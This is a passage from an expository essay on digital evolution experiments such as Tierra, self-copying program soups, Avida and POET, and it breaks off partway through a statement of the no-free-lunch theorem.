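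Pattee was mainly concerned with whether software could be alive, which is a separate question from whether it can evolve. The philosopher Mark Bedau lists him among those who ridicule the idea of living software, although others have counted him as a guarded supporter. Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, found no convincing example of a living system in software, and no firm argument that one is impossible.

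Robert Pennock, a philosopher at Michigan State University who has also worked on experiments with digital organisms, asks in *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007) what separates a simulation of something from another instance of it. He regards digital organisms as an instance of natural selection because the computer actually copies, alters and eliminates programs. An *introduction to digital evolution* on the website of the International Society for Artificial Life compares the case to evolution in plants, which nobody would call a simulation of evolution in animals.

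Pennock can accept Pattee's distinction between simulating a process and realizing it, and claim that digital organisms realize evolution. Whether they do depends on what the computer is doing.

Suppose a biologist uses a spreadsheet to follow the fast and slow programs from the previous section, which leave 1.1 and 1.0 copies per round. If p is the fast variant's share of the population, its share in the next row is 1.1p / (1.1p + 1 − p). Starting at 50%, the share rises to 52.4%, then 54.8%, and passes 99% after 49 rounds. But each row holds only a number, the spreadsheet contains neither program, and the biologist typed in the 1.1. This is a simulation in Pattee's sense, even if its predictions are perfect.

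Pennock is right about the case where the two programs are actually running in a computer's memory and copying themselves. Anyone who inspects the memory can find and count the copies. The 1.1 results from how many steps each program needs to make a copy, so the biologist has to measure it instead of typing it in. If a copying error changes one instruction, the new variant may be faster or slower, or fail to run at all, and often the only way to find out is to run it.

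In many simulations, evolution is real in one sense and simulated in another. In a model of rabbits and foxes, each rabbit might be a record that includes its running speed. Records with higher speeds are more likely to survive, and the computer copies the survivors with small changes. There are no rabbits, so the evolution of rabbits is only simulated. But the computer does copy the records, and those with higher speeds leave more copies, so the records themselves evolve. What they show about real rabbits depends on how well the programmer understood rabbits.

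A critic writing in The New Atlantis rejects all of this because, he argues, a digital organism is not a physical thing. We could write its code on a blackboard and work through the steps by hand, and nobody would think the chalk had evolved. He adds that a running program moves between a computer's memory banks and registers, so we could not point to any piece of matter as the organism.

Strings written in chalk could evolve even though the chalk itself would not. Medieval scribes made mistakes when they copied manuscripts, and later scribes copied the mistakes. Scholars can now use those mistakes to draw family trees of the texts, although no sheet of parchment descended from another. Genes also move from one piece of matter to another. By the 74th transfer in Spiegelman's experiment, hardly any of the original atoms can have been left. The sequence had passed from molecule to molecule,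 just as a program's code passes from one part of memory to another. The code always exists in some physical form, which is why cutting the power destroys it.

The New Atlantis critic's better objection is that researchers choose numbers for their digital worlds with little regard for measurements of real organisms, then draw conclusions about how eyes could have evolved. This is a good reason to be careful about what digital evolution can show about eyes, but it gives no reason to doubt that the programs undergo selection.

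### Tierra

Around 1990, Thomas Ray, a biologist then at the University of Delaware, ran the best-known experiment with self-copying programs. His system, Tierra, ran many small programs in one block of memory, which he called the soup.

Ray wrote the first program himself. This "ancestor" has 80 instructions, and 48 of them do nothing when they run. As Ray (1995) explains, they form twelve groups of four, which act as markers so that the program can find its own beginning, its end and the parts in between. It reproduces as follows:

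1. It finds the markers at its two ends and works out its length.
2. It asks for a free block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It divides, and the copy starts to run as a separate program. The parent returns to step 2.

Tierra occasionally flips a bit in memory, so some copies differ from their parents. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, a "time slicer" divides the computer's time evenly, and a "reaper" removes the oldest programs and those that have made the most errors. Ray explained that without the reaper, there would be no room for new programs. These rules don't give the programs a score.

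Before long, programs with only 45 instructions appeared. They had lost the part that does the copying, so they could not reproduce alone. But Tierra's programs can read and run each other's code, though not overwrite it. When a short program searched for the marker at the start of the copying procedure, it could find a neighbour's marker and run the neighbour's procedure. Ray called these programs parasites. They multiplied quickly because they had less to copy than their hosts, but they needed hosts nearby.

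In Ray's pictures of a soup of 60,000 bytes, hosts with 80 instructions at first fill most of the memory and parasites are rare. The parasites then become very common and the hosts rare. A new kind of host appears, with 79 instructions, which the parasites cannot exploit. It spreads, confines the parasites to one end of the memory, and comes to dominate the soup as the parasites decline toward extinction. In other runs, programs evolved that could reproduce only in cooperative groups, and then cheats evolved that exploited those groups.

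Nobody had programmed parasitism or resistance into Tierra. Ray (1996), in *Ecological Evolution*, explains that they arose because other programs are a large part of each program's environment. As one kind becomes common, it creates opportunities for others. A spreadsheet of gene frequencies could include resistance to parasites only if its author had already thought of it.

Programs evolved to be shorter even without parasitism. Where conditions favoured small size, programs that could still copy themselves unaided shrank overnight from 80 instructions to as few as 22, in a little over 1,500 generations. The Messenger reports that the 22-instruction program copied itself almost six times faster than the ancestor. It was 72.5% shorter than the ancestor, close to the 83% reduction in Spiegelman's RNA, and for much the same reason. In Ray's runs, programs shrank fastest when mutations affected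 about one program in four per generation. At higher rates, the whole community sometimes died out. Some programs in Tierra also grew, the largest to over 23,000 instructions, but length alone is not a sign of intelligence.

### Self-copiers that nobody wrote

Ray supplied a working self-copier, so a critic could say that he had done the hard part. Researchers have also started without one. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) credits John Koza with noticing that a random search could find self-copying programs in the language Lisp.

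In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues studied the question on a much larger scale at Google. They filled a soup with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible bytes were instructions in their main language, BFF, and nearly all the others did nothing. The instructions could move two pointers along the program, add one to a byte or subtract one from it, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and form a loop.

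In each round, or "epoch", the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair end to end and ran the result as a single program. It then separated the two halves and returned them to the population. Since code and data shared the same space, a program could overwrite itself or its partner. The computer did not score the programs or add or remove any. If a program copied itself over its partner, the next round started with two copies of it.

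A soup full of copies compresses to a much smaller file than a soup of random bytes, so the researchers used compression to detect when self-copiers had taken over. This happened within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. In one run that the researchers traced byte by byte, the first self-copier appeared at epoch 2,355, and a different family later replaced it.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tested whether the self-copiers had been there from the start. When they stopped the runs after 128 epochs, self-copiers had taken over only 3 of 1,000 soups. A self-copier can be destroyed before it spreads, so they put a hand-written one into each soup, and it took over in 22% of these short runs. These results suggest that fewer than 2% of random soups contained a self-copier at the start. In another test, they turned off random mutation and fixed the order in which programs met, and self-copiers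 still took over about half the time. They concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

Some of the same researchers have since corrected that conclusion. Compression detects a self-copier only after it has spread, so the 2024 experiments could not distinguish its first appearance from its later spread. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that runs a program next to random bytes for five generations and checks whether most of the program survives. They then compared several ways of producing new programs.

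| How new programs arise | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Programs run in pairs | 5,000,000 |
| Every byte is random | 29,000,000 |
| Each byte has an even chance of being an instruction | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 counted as an instruction | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one program apart for copying. A researcher has to know the language to choose it, so the comparison is partly between blind and informed search. When Knierim and colleagues changed one byte in 200 at a time, the best-informed mutation needed 1.9 million programs, while completely random mutation needed 950 million. Letting programs interact is not an especially good way to find a self-copier, but it is needed for a self-copier to spread, since a program that never meets another has nothing to copy itself onto.

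In *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, an interview published before the correction, Cashin-Garbutt (2025) asked Agüera y Arcas whether synthetic life evolves in the same way as biological life. He thought that it does, and that his experiments show evolution at work even before there is biology. The later results make it harder to accept that evolution is at work before the first self-copier appears, because chance alone can produce one. Natural selection can start once a self-copier exists and begins to spread.

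The experiments meet a demand that Pattee made in 1995, quoted in the lecture notes *The logical Mechanisms of Life*, that artificial life "must be compared with a real or an artificial nonliving world". Tierra had no such world because Ray put a self-copier in it at the start. A random soup starts out nonliving, so researchers can compare it before and after the takeover.

### Copying and calculating

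Self-copying alone does not make a program good at anything else. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, July 2026) reported another experiment at Google, in which random programs evolved both to copy themselves and to do arithmetic.

The experiment used 524,288 programs of 32 random bytes in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor from the 1970s. The programs were on 32 separate grids, and each grid had its own polynomial for the programs to calculate, such as 2n, n² + n or n³ + n² + n. The Z80 has no multiply instruction, so a program has to calculate n² by adding n repeatedly in a loop.

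Before a program could run with a partner, the computer tested it on three inputs between 0 and 15. If the program got all three right, its chance of interacting rose from 30% to between 70% and 100%, with higher chances for faster programs. The partner was usually a neighbour, but 5% of the time it came from anywhere in the population. As in the 2024 experiments, the computer joined the two programs, ran them and cut them apart. It never copied a program, even one that passed the test.

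This setup combines breeding with self-copying. People chose the polynomials, but the only reward they gave for correct answers was more chances to interact. Programs that could copy themselves eventually overwrote any that calculated perfectly but couldn't copy themselves.

The first self-copiers to spread used all 32 bytes for copying. They drove out programs that could solve the tasks, so the number of solved tasks fell. Later, self-copiers appeared that used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. These needed only a few bytes for copying, which left room for arithmetic, and the number of solved tasks rose again. They also survived mutation better, because most of their bytes could change without affecting the copying.

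Cicala and colleagues ran several controls:

- Without the tests, LDIR programs still took over, but more slowly, even though every program was now free to interact at every opportunity.
- With LDIR and two related instructions disabled, programs evolved a loop that copies one byte at a time. With the tests, this method reliably replaced the original one. Without them, it had not finished doing so after ten million epochs.
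- With copying built into the system, programs became better at arithmetic. On average, over 96% of runs solved a given quadratic task, compared with about 50–60% when copying had to evolve. For cubic tasks, the figures were 21–31% and 4–7%. Each version had 2,000 runs of a million epochs.

So evolving the self-copying is a handicap for someone who only wants the arithmetic. A task counted as solved when at least 10% of the programs on its grid gave the right answer for all 16 inputs, so a solved task doesn't mean that every program in the population could do it.

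Running all 32 tasks side by side also helped, because a program that had solved an easy polynomial could land on another grid and become the starting point for a harder one. When the researchers gave the entire population a single task instead, it solved only some of the simplest, at most 15 of the 32, even with partial credit for nearly right answers.

In some runs, programs evolved to exploit a difference between tests and interactions. One of the processor's registers, D, held the input during a test and was usually not zero, but it always started at zero during an interaction. The researchers had not intended this as a signal. The programs checked D and skipped the copying during tests, where it only wasted time. One of them did this with two bytes that the processor read as part of a memory address on one path and as the copy instruction LDIR on the other.

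These are small achievements. The tasks all came from one family of polynomials, and 32 bytes leave little room for anything more complex. But the programs did change through copying, error and unequal reproduction, and the reply to the storm argument depends only on that.

### What people supply

In all these experiments, people still build the computer, pay for the electricity and choose the instruction set, and the choice of instruction set can decide whether self-copiers appear. One version of the language Forth has a self-copier that is a single byte long. In a soup of 131,072 random programs, about 500 should begin with this byte, and self-copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest self-copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant that allowed one of 25 bytes,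 but no self-copier appeared in either version after billions of executions. This is not surprising, because there are about 10^60 possible strings of 25 bytes.

The memory rules matter just as much. In Coreworld, which preceded Tierra, self-copying programs overwrote each other until none worked. Ray prevented this in Tierra by letting each program write only to memory allocated to it. In the Z80 experiments, the stack, where the processor stores temporary data, starts at the far end of the partner program's memory. A program that puts its own bytes on the stack therefore overwrites its partner, which is how the first self-copiers worked.

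Ray called the computer's architecture "the physics and chemistry of the universe they live in". The New Atlantis critic thinks this comparison is badly mistaken, because gravity belongs to copper and silicon by nature, whereas people impose a program's logic on them from outside. We can erase the program without changing the copper, but we can't take away gravity and keep the copper.

He is right that an instruction set is not a law of nature. It is an arrangement of matter that works by the same physics as everything else. Viruses depend on cells and maize depends on farmers' fields, neither of which they made, yet both evolve. The human choices do limit what the experiments can show about how easily life begins, because the researchers could choose languages in which a short program can copy itself.

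A more important difference is that a cell makes its own copying machinery. Its DNA contains the instructions for the proteins that read and copy it, so those proteins can evolve too. A BFF program contains no instructions for building the interpreter, the software that runs it. In this respect it is closer to Spiegelman's RNA, which needed an enzyme from outside, than to a cell. Agüera y Arcas described his programs to Cashin-Garbutt as replicators of the kind proposed by the mathematician John von Neumann, but von Neumann's theoretical self-reproducing machine builds its own copying machinery, as a cell does. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) draws a similar contrast between the fixed interpreter in these experiments and Nils Barricelli's pioneering work, in which "norms" defined the rules of interaction themselves.

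Digital organisms cannot change the instructions they are written in, but even this may not make them different in kind from cells. Cells cannot change the laws of chemistry, but they carry a genetic code and the machinery to read it, both built on top of those laws. Because an interpreter is a program, a digital organism with enough memory could similarly carry its own, written in the fixed instructions, and pass it on to its copies with occasional errors. However, a program of 32 or 64 bytes has hardly any room for an interpreter.

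## Does evolution left to itself lead to intelligence?

Programs can evolve inside a computer without becoming more intelligent, because intelligence spreads only where it helps reproduction more than it hinders it. Spiegelman's RNA and many of Ray's programs left more copies by getting shorter. Any more intelligent competitor would have had to make up for the extra time needed to copy its greater length.

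### What intelligence costs

Suppose a program takes 100 steps to copy itself, and a mutant has an extra routine that solves some problem but raises the total to 125 steps. If the mutant gets 30% more processor time for solving the problem, it copies itself 1.30 / 1.25 = 1.04 times as fast as the original, and it spreads. If it gets only 20% more, it copies itself at 0.96 times the original's rate. Starting from equal numbers, there would be about one mutant for every eight originals after 50 rounds, and the routine would die out even though it solves the problem and brings the mutant extra processor time.

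Brains are among the organs that use the most energy in a vertebrate's body, and their energy demands can outweigh the benefits of better thinking or even favour smaller brains, according to *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*. Biologists in Sweden have studied this trade-off by breeding guppies for large or small brains. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, report that large-brained females did better in a learning task, and defend this interpretation against two critics, Healy and Rowe. But the large-brained fish also had smaller guts. Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, checked whether they made up for this by eating more readily or digesting their food better, and found no difference in either.

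Many parasites have gone further and lost whole organs. Myxozoans are tiny parasites, one of which causes whirling disease in fish. *Agent of Whirling Disease Meets Orphan Worm* places them among the cnidarians, the group that includes jellyfish and corals. Their free-living ancestors had a gut, nerve cells and sensory cells. Myxozoans have lost all three, though the loss of nerves may not be complete. *A myxozoan genome reveals mosaic evolution in a parasitic cnidarian* reports that one species still has five genes associated with the receiving side of nerve connections. It might therefore have a miniature nervous system, but there is no evidence of nerves like those of its free-living relatives.

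The evolutionary process that produced the human brain also produced dicyemids, parasites related to flatworms. An adult dicyemid has only about 30 cells, according to Lu, Kanda and colleagues (2019) in *Dicyemid Mesozoans*. *Dicyemida and Orthonectida* reports that dicyemids also have fewer genes for the parts of nerves and muscles than other animals with left and right sides. Bodily simplification is common in the evolution of parasites, according to *Substantial Hierarchical Reductions of Genetic and Morphological Traits*. A parasite that gets its food and shelter from a host has much less use for a nervous system and can put the energy into reproduction instead.

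### Paying programs to calculate

One way to try to make self-copying programs more competent is to reward competence. In 1993, Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created a system that does this, called Avida. It resembles Tierra, but its programs can also gain extra processor time by performing calculations. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that the researchers choose the calculations and the rewards.

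*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports the best-known Avida experiment. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself but couldn't calculate anything. Of the program's 50 instructions, 15 did the copying and the other 35 did nothing. Mutations could delete instructions, change them or insert new ones from a set of 26. Every new program replaced a neighbour or its own parent, so the population stayed the same size.

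Programs could read in strings of 32 bits and earn a reward by outputting the correct result of any of nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU ("equals"), gives a one wherever two strings have the same bit and a zero wherever they differ. Only one of the 26 instructions does any logic. It performs NAND ("not and"), which gives a zero where both strings have a one, and a one everywhere else. A program therefore has to build EQU out of NANDs, and it needs at least five. With the short strings X = 0011 and Y = 0101, this is one way to do it:

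| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X nand Y | 1110 |
| 2 | X nand (result of step 1) | 1101 |
| 3 | Y nand (result of step 1) | 1011 |
| 4 | (result of step 2) nand (result of step 3) | 0110 |
| 5 | (result of step 4) nand itself | 1001 |

The last result has ones in the first and fourth places, where X and Y agree. The four intermediate results were also rewarded. Step 1 is NAND, which doubled a program's processor time. Steps 2 and 3 are two versions of the same function, OR_N ("one or not the other"), which multiplied it by 4. Step 4 is XOR ("one or the other but not both"), which multiplied it by 16. EQU multiplied it by 32. A function that needed at least n NANDs multiplied processor time by 2^n, and a program that performed several functions got the product of their rewards. The eight simpler functions together multiplied processor time by about a million, and adding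 EQU raised this to about 34 million. Performing the same function twice brought no extra reward.

Avida also gave each program processor time in proportion to its length, whereas Tierra's time slicer divided time evenly, which favoured short programs. Lenski and colleagues had largely removed that pressure, so extra instructions put their programs at less of a disadvantage than Ray's.

The runs lasted nearly 16,000 generations at the ancestor's speed, with these results:

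| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row combines 36 environments, one for each way of leaving out one or two of the simpler functions. EQU evolved at least once in every one of them, so no single function or pair of functions was an essential step. But when none of the simpler functions earned anything, EQU never evolved. This wasn't for lack of attempts. The populations with only the EQU reward tried about 21 million different programs each, compared with 12 million in the populations with all nine rewards. (Fifty failures don't prove that success was impossible. If 6% of such populations could evolve EQU, an experiment of this size would still miss it about one time in twenty.)

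Some of the mutations that led to EQU lowered fitness. Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage through every mutation and found that EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Step 110 was one of the most harmful, destroying the program's ability to perform NAND and cutting its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had the resulting code, but one of them produced the offspring that performed EQU. To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation, the researchers reversed it in the successful program, which could then no longer perform EQU. In three of the 23 successful populations, the first program to perform EQU depended on a harmful mutation in the step before.

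That first program in the traced lineage had 60 instructions. Removing any one of 35 of them destroyed EQU, and 22 of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. The simpler rewards mattered so much because selection for simpler functions had already assembled most of the parts, and the last mutation only completed the arrangement.

### Learning to follow a trail

Logic functions are a long way from intelligence, but learning is closer. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning* (2020), Pontes, Mobley and colleagues used Avida to see whether programs could evolve the ability to learn, within their lifetimes, to link a cue with the right action.

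Each program started at the beginning of a winding trail of nutrients. Programs could evolve to use instructions for moving, turning and sensing the number at their position. The number was 0 where the trail went straight and −1 off the trail. Two other numbers marked left and right turns, and the computer chose them at random from 1 to 100 at the start of each life. No program could inherit the knowledge that 37 meant left, since 37 might mean right in the next generation or not appear at all. But the two numbers kept their meanings throughout each life, so a program could learn them.

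A program's score was the number of new trail positions it visited minus the steps it took off the trail, divided by the length of the trail. The computer ran the offspring of high scorers faster, so they reproduced sooner. The ancestor could reproduce, using a single instruction, but could not sense or move.

The most common successful strategy was "error recovery", which did not involve learning. A program using it might turn right at every turn cue and, if that took it off the trail, step back and turn left instead. It made this mistake at every left turn but still scored about 80%. A program that learned made the mistake once, stored the number that had caused it and got the remaining turns right, scoring 97% or more.

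Pontes and colleagues ran 50 populations in each of four environments. In three, the start of the trail was predictable; in one of these, for example, the first turn was always to the right. Programs in 54 of these 150 populations evolved to finish the trail, but only 11 of the 54 did it by learning. In the fourth environment, the first two turns were unpredictable, and no population evolved a program that got past the first turn. Learning would have been just as useful there, but the populations had no easier behavior to evolve first.

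When learning did evolve, it came suddenly. In one lineage, a single mutation raised the score from 81% to 98%. The mutation connected the program's existing ability to recover from errors with instructions for storing a cue in memory, which the program had carried for many generations without using.

In a second experiment, the researchers swapped the meanings of the turn cues near the end of each trail, so that programs would benefit from learning a new association. Of 900 populations, 18 evolved at least some ability to do this, and 10 of those could keep relearning however often the cues changed. Ferguson and Ofria (2023) later used the same behaviour to study how earlier mutations make a trait more likely to evolve, and they describe the behaviour as "rare yet evolvable".

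Pontes and colleagues suggest that learning was rare partly because error recovery already worked well. A learning program may also take longer to run, and a shorter program that makes more mistakes can still reproduce sooner. Lack of memory doesn't seem to have been the problem, since cutting memory from 26 numbers to two made no significant difference. As with the parasites, selection did not preserve an ability that was no longer useful. In the environments where cues never changed, some lineages that could relearn many times evolved into ones that could learn only once.

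### Evolving eyes

In *What if eye...?*, Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025), from Lund University, MIT and other institutions, also evolved eyes in simulated animals, or agents. Each agent is a small sphere that controls its speed and direction in a three-dimensional world. Its genes can determine how many eyes it has, where they are, how many light receptors each eye contains, and the properties of its pupil and lens.

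An evolutionary algorithm with a population of 16 picks designs to try, so these agents do not copy themselves. A separate program trains each agent's neural network by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). The network starts from scratch each time, so agents inherit the design of their eyes but not the skills earlier agents learned. After up to a million training steps, the agent's average score over six trials becomes its fitness. In one task, agents have to get through a maze as fast as possible without hitting the walls. In another, they have to find food among similar-looking poison, gaining 10 points for reaching food and losing 10 for reaching poison, with further points for progress towards the food.

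All the populations started with agents that had one eye containing a single receptor. After 50 generations in the maze, where a wide view helped, most agents had seven eyes spread around the body with four receptors each. In the food task, where sharper vision helped agents tell food from poison, the population converged on two forward-facing eyes with 225 receptors each.

Tiwary and colleagues then took the eyes from the food task and let only the pupil evolve. It shrank to a pinhole, which gives a sharper image but lets in little light. After 30 generations, they let lenses evolve too. The first random lenses made performance worse, but later ones began to focus light, and the pupils widened again. By generation 130, the best agents could reliably pick out the food.

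In a statement from Lund University, Dan-Eric Nilsson, one of the researchers, says that a complete vision system arose "without instructing the computer how it should come to be". This is true of the arrangement of the eyes, since nobody programmed the algorithm to put two at the front for one task and seven around the body for the other. But people decided that an agent could have eyes, pupils and lenses, and which of their properties could vary.

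The experiment also provides little evidence about when a brain that takes a lot of energy to run would evolve, because the scoring rule doesn't deduct points for eyes or neurons. To study brain size, the researchers set the sizes of the neural networks by hand. Larger networks did better only if the eyes were sharp enough to supply them with useful detail.

### Did the experimenters do the designing?

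Jonathan Bartlett argues in *Can computers simply evolve greater intelligence?* (Mind Matters) that the two Avida studies only moved the design from one place to another. EQU evolved only when simpler functions were rewarded, and learning evolved only when trails were predictable. If evolution works only in a particular kind of environment, he says, then "the environment must be designed". He takes this idea from William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design who also appeals to theorems about search.

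Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to say that they had "stacked the deck". They replied that evolutionary theory itself requires simpler functions to be useful along the way. Another reply is that a list of rewards is very different from a design. The list named nine functions and what each was worth, but it gave no program for performing any of them, so anyone working from it would still have had to do the programming. The 23 successful populations took between 51 and 721 steps to reach EQU, and they needed between 17 and 43 instructions to perform it.

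Bartlett is also wrong to infer that if evolution needs an environment with certain features, somebody must have designed that environment. Reef-building corals need warm, shallow water, but this doesn't show that somebody designed the sea. People did choose the environment in Avida, and biologists would have to determine whether natural environments offer similar intermediate steps.

The EQU experiment partly supports each side. Bartlett can cite the 50 failures as evidence that selection achieves nothing very complex when only the final result is rewarded. But he also says that nothing complex evolved without "the exact right environment", and the other 36 environments contradict this. EQU still evolved about a third of the time when any one or two of the simpler rewards were left out. Lenski and colleagues did not test leaving out three to seven of them, so we don't know how few would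 have been enough.

Bartlett's criticism doesn't weaken the breeding reading of the claim, since supplying a good set of rewards is the breeder's job, but it is much more serious for the hands-off reading. Avida's designers knew what they were aiming for and doubled the reward for each extra NAND. Nobody knows how to write a similar scale of rewards from simple self-copying to general intelligence, and on the hands-off reading nobody is supposed to, so the intermediate rewards would have to arise by themselves.

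Some of Bartlett's other objections have better answers. He objects that Avida's ancestor contained a hand-written copying loop, but Google's random soups later produced self-copiers without one. He also objects that the trail experiments packed abilities such as sensing and moving into single instructions, when an animal would need many genes for them. This is a fair point about sensing, but when Pontes and colleagues removed the instruction for stepping backwards, many populations evolved an equivalent from other instructions.

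He adds that because the built-in instructions can't mutate internally, the system leaves out the problems that arise when one gene affects several traits. But in the programs made from those instructions, a single mutation very often affects several functions. In Lenski and colleagues' experiment, 20 of the 23 mutations that completed EQU destroyed at least one other function.

### Why artificial evolution levels off

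Even with a graded environment, progress tends to stop. An Avida program that performs all nine logic functions has no more rewards to earn, so it can improve only by copying itself more efficiently. In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced, this point came at step 306 of 344. Pontes and colleagues call their system open-ended because programs can combine its basic instructions in so many ways, but a program still can't do better than finishing the trail without a mistake.

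Researchers have struggled to say what should count as open-ended evolution. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, list four things that such a process might go on producing:

- interesting new kinds of entities and interactions;
- improvements in the ability to evolve;
- major transitions, in which things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger whole that reproduces as a unit;
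- new meanings, as when people combine the tags on a web service in new ways.

A process can have one of these without the others. Packard and colleagues admit they disagreed on the best way to divide up the subject.

Much of the difficulty lies in defining "interesting". A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on never repeats itself, but its output isn't interesting in the way the history of life is. Hintze built a simple evolving system that never stopped producing new entities, but they were all statistically similar. To tell such cases apart, Dolson and colleagues developed a set of measures called MODES, which estimates a system's potential for change, novelty, complexity and ecological variety. A system's score can rise on one measure while staying flat on another. Bedau and colleagues instead ran a learning algorithm over patent records and counted a new group of inventions as interesting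 if it was statistically distinct enough for the algorithm to detect.

Open-ended evolution is also hard to measure, because researchers can only collect statistics on kinds of things they have thought of in advance, and an open-ended process should produce kinds they didn't anticipate. A common workaround is to define an enormous space of possibilities and start the population in one small corner of it. The system then looks open-ended until it reaches the limits of the space.

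Those limits are also one proposed cause of levelling off. Rasmussen and Sibani distinguish optimization, which finds better solutions within a fixed space, from expansion, which makes the space itself larger. Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry is an attempt at expansion. It scores the fitness of both single particles and groups using a hash function, which turns any input into a more or less arbitrary number. With 1,000 kinds of particle, there are about 500,000 possible pairs and 167 million possible groups of three. Larger groups did evolve, so the system kept reaching new parts of the space. But a high hash score doesn't mean that a group is good at anything else, and this kind of growth has no obvious connection with intelligence.

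Simulated evolution may also stall because its worlds are too small. The Avida populations had 3,600 members and the eye experiment had 16, while Packard and colleagues cite an estimate of about a trillion species of microbes on Earth. Alastair Channon tested the effect of size in Geb, a system of competing simulated creatures with neural networks. Their maximum complexity continued to rise as he enlarged the world and allowed more neurons, but only logarithmically. Under a strictly logarithmic rule, doubling the complexity found in a world of size 1,000 would take a world of size 1,000,000, and doubling it again would take a world of size one trillion. If other systems behave like this, more computing power will help, but large gains in complexity would take enormous amounts of it unless something else also changes.

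A third possible cause is a fixed encoding. In Avida, the instruction set and the rules of mutation stay the same throughout a run. Tim Taylor has considered systems in which the organisms' own code controls how they produce variation, so that evolution itself could improve. Pattee and Sayama suggest that open-endedness may be a product of evolution. If they are right, a programmer can't expect it from the first self-copier, just as one couldn't expect the first cell to have an animal's flexible genetics.

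These causes could all be acting together, and nobody has yet separated them convincingly. Packard and colleagues concluded in 2019 that artificial systems still couldn't match the open-endedness of biological evolution, and that researchers didn't understand its causes well enough to engineer it. They also mention systems that keep producing novelty without any evident selection for adaptation. One is novelty search, an algorithm that rewards candidates for being different from earlier ones, which is much easier than being intelligent. Roli and colleagues argued that open-endedness requires agency, but these systems make it doubtful that every kind does.

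### Evolving the problems too

If fixed tasks are part of the trouble, a natural remedy is to let the tasks evolve along with the programs that solve them. Hillis did this with his evolving test cases, and it happened unplanned in Tierra, where parasites and hosts became problems for each other. In 2019, Rui Wang and colleagues at Uber AI Labs built a more ambitious system called POET, in which simulated two-legged walkers must cross obstacle courses with gaps, steps and stumps.

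POET keeps a collection of courses, each with its own walker, and makes new courses by changing old ones at random. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the existing walkers. It also sometimes tests walkers on each other's courses, and replaces a course's walker if another does better. Some of the courses were so difficult that the same training method failed when started on them from scratch. POET's walkers could cross them because they had practised on other courses first. The earlier courses played the same role as the simpler logic functions in Avida, except that no person had to choose them.

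The first version of POET could vary only a few features of a course, and it eventually ran out of new challenges. An enhanced version in 2020 used small evolving networks to generate the terrain. The measure of progress was the number of new courses that the system both invented and solved, and this number kept rising after the original version's had levelled off. Both versions could still produce only better walkers, because every problem was a piece of ground to cross.

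OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 successor, gets around this by having a language model write new tasks as computer code and judge which are interesting. This allows a much wider variety of tasks, but the model learned what is interesting from human writing. So although the system may be a good way to breed capable programs, it can't show what evolution would do without human guidance.

Two of the most detailed recent experiments kept their tasks fixed. The 2025 eye experiment used separate, unchanging tasks, and in Google's 2026 experiment with self-copying programs, people chose all 32 polynomials in advance. Tiwary and colleagues suggest evolving predators and prey together, so that any improvement on one side makes the other side's problem harder. Such an arms race could drive improvement for longer than a fixed task can, but it might favor speed, camouflage or rapid breeding instead of intelligence,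 depending on the resources each requires.

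## Can one search procedure be best for every problem?

Evolutionary algorithms have designed airfoils, steered simulated ants and found programs for logic functions, so it is natural to hope that a good enough version would do well on any problem. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, thinks this hope was once fairly common. He reproduces a diagram of it, in which specialised methods are best on their own problems and a genetic algorithm beats random search on every problem.

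No search procedure is best for every problem. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search procedures perform equally well when averaged over all possible objective functions. A procedure that does better than another on some functions must therefore do worse on others. On average, random guessing is as good as a genetic algorithm, and hill climbing, which moves to better neighbours, finds high scores no faster than hill descending, which moves to worse ones.

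### The theorem and its proof

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The search space and the set of possible scores are both finite.
- The procedure learns about the objective function only by scoring candidates, and it never scores the same candidate twice.
- The cost of a search is the number of candidates scored, however long the computer takes over each one.
- Every possible objective function counts equally in the average.

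Digital computers meet the first condition because they store numbers with a limited number of digits. For functions of real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that the theorem fails except in a few extreme cases, although mathematicians disagree about how to frame the question for such functions.

Ordinary evolutionary algorithms break the rule against repeats. In the two generations worked by hand earlier, the genetic algorithm scored twelve strings, but only eight were distinct. Wolpert and Macready would count this as eight tries. A procedure that repeats itself can be worse than random search simply because it wastes time on strings it has already scored, but a programmer can prevent this by storing the old scores.

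In symbols, let X be the search space, with |X| candidates, and let Y be the set of possible scores, with |Y| members. An objective function f gives each candidate one of the scores, so there are |Y|^|X| possible functions. After m tries, a procedure has seen a sequence of m scores, which we can call d. For any two procedures A and B, any m and any d:

Σ P(d | f, m, A) = Σ P(d | f, m, B)

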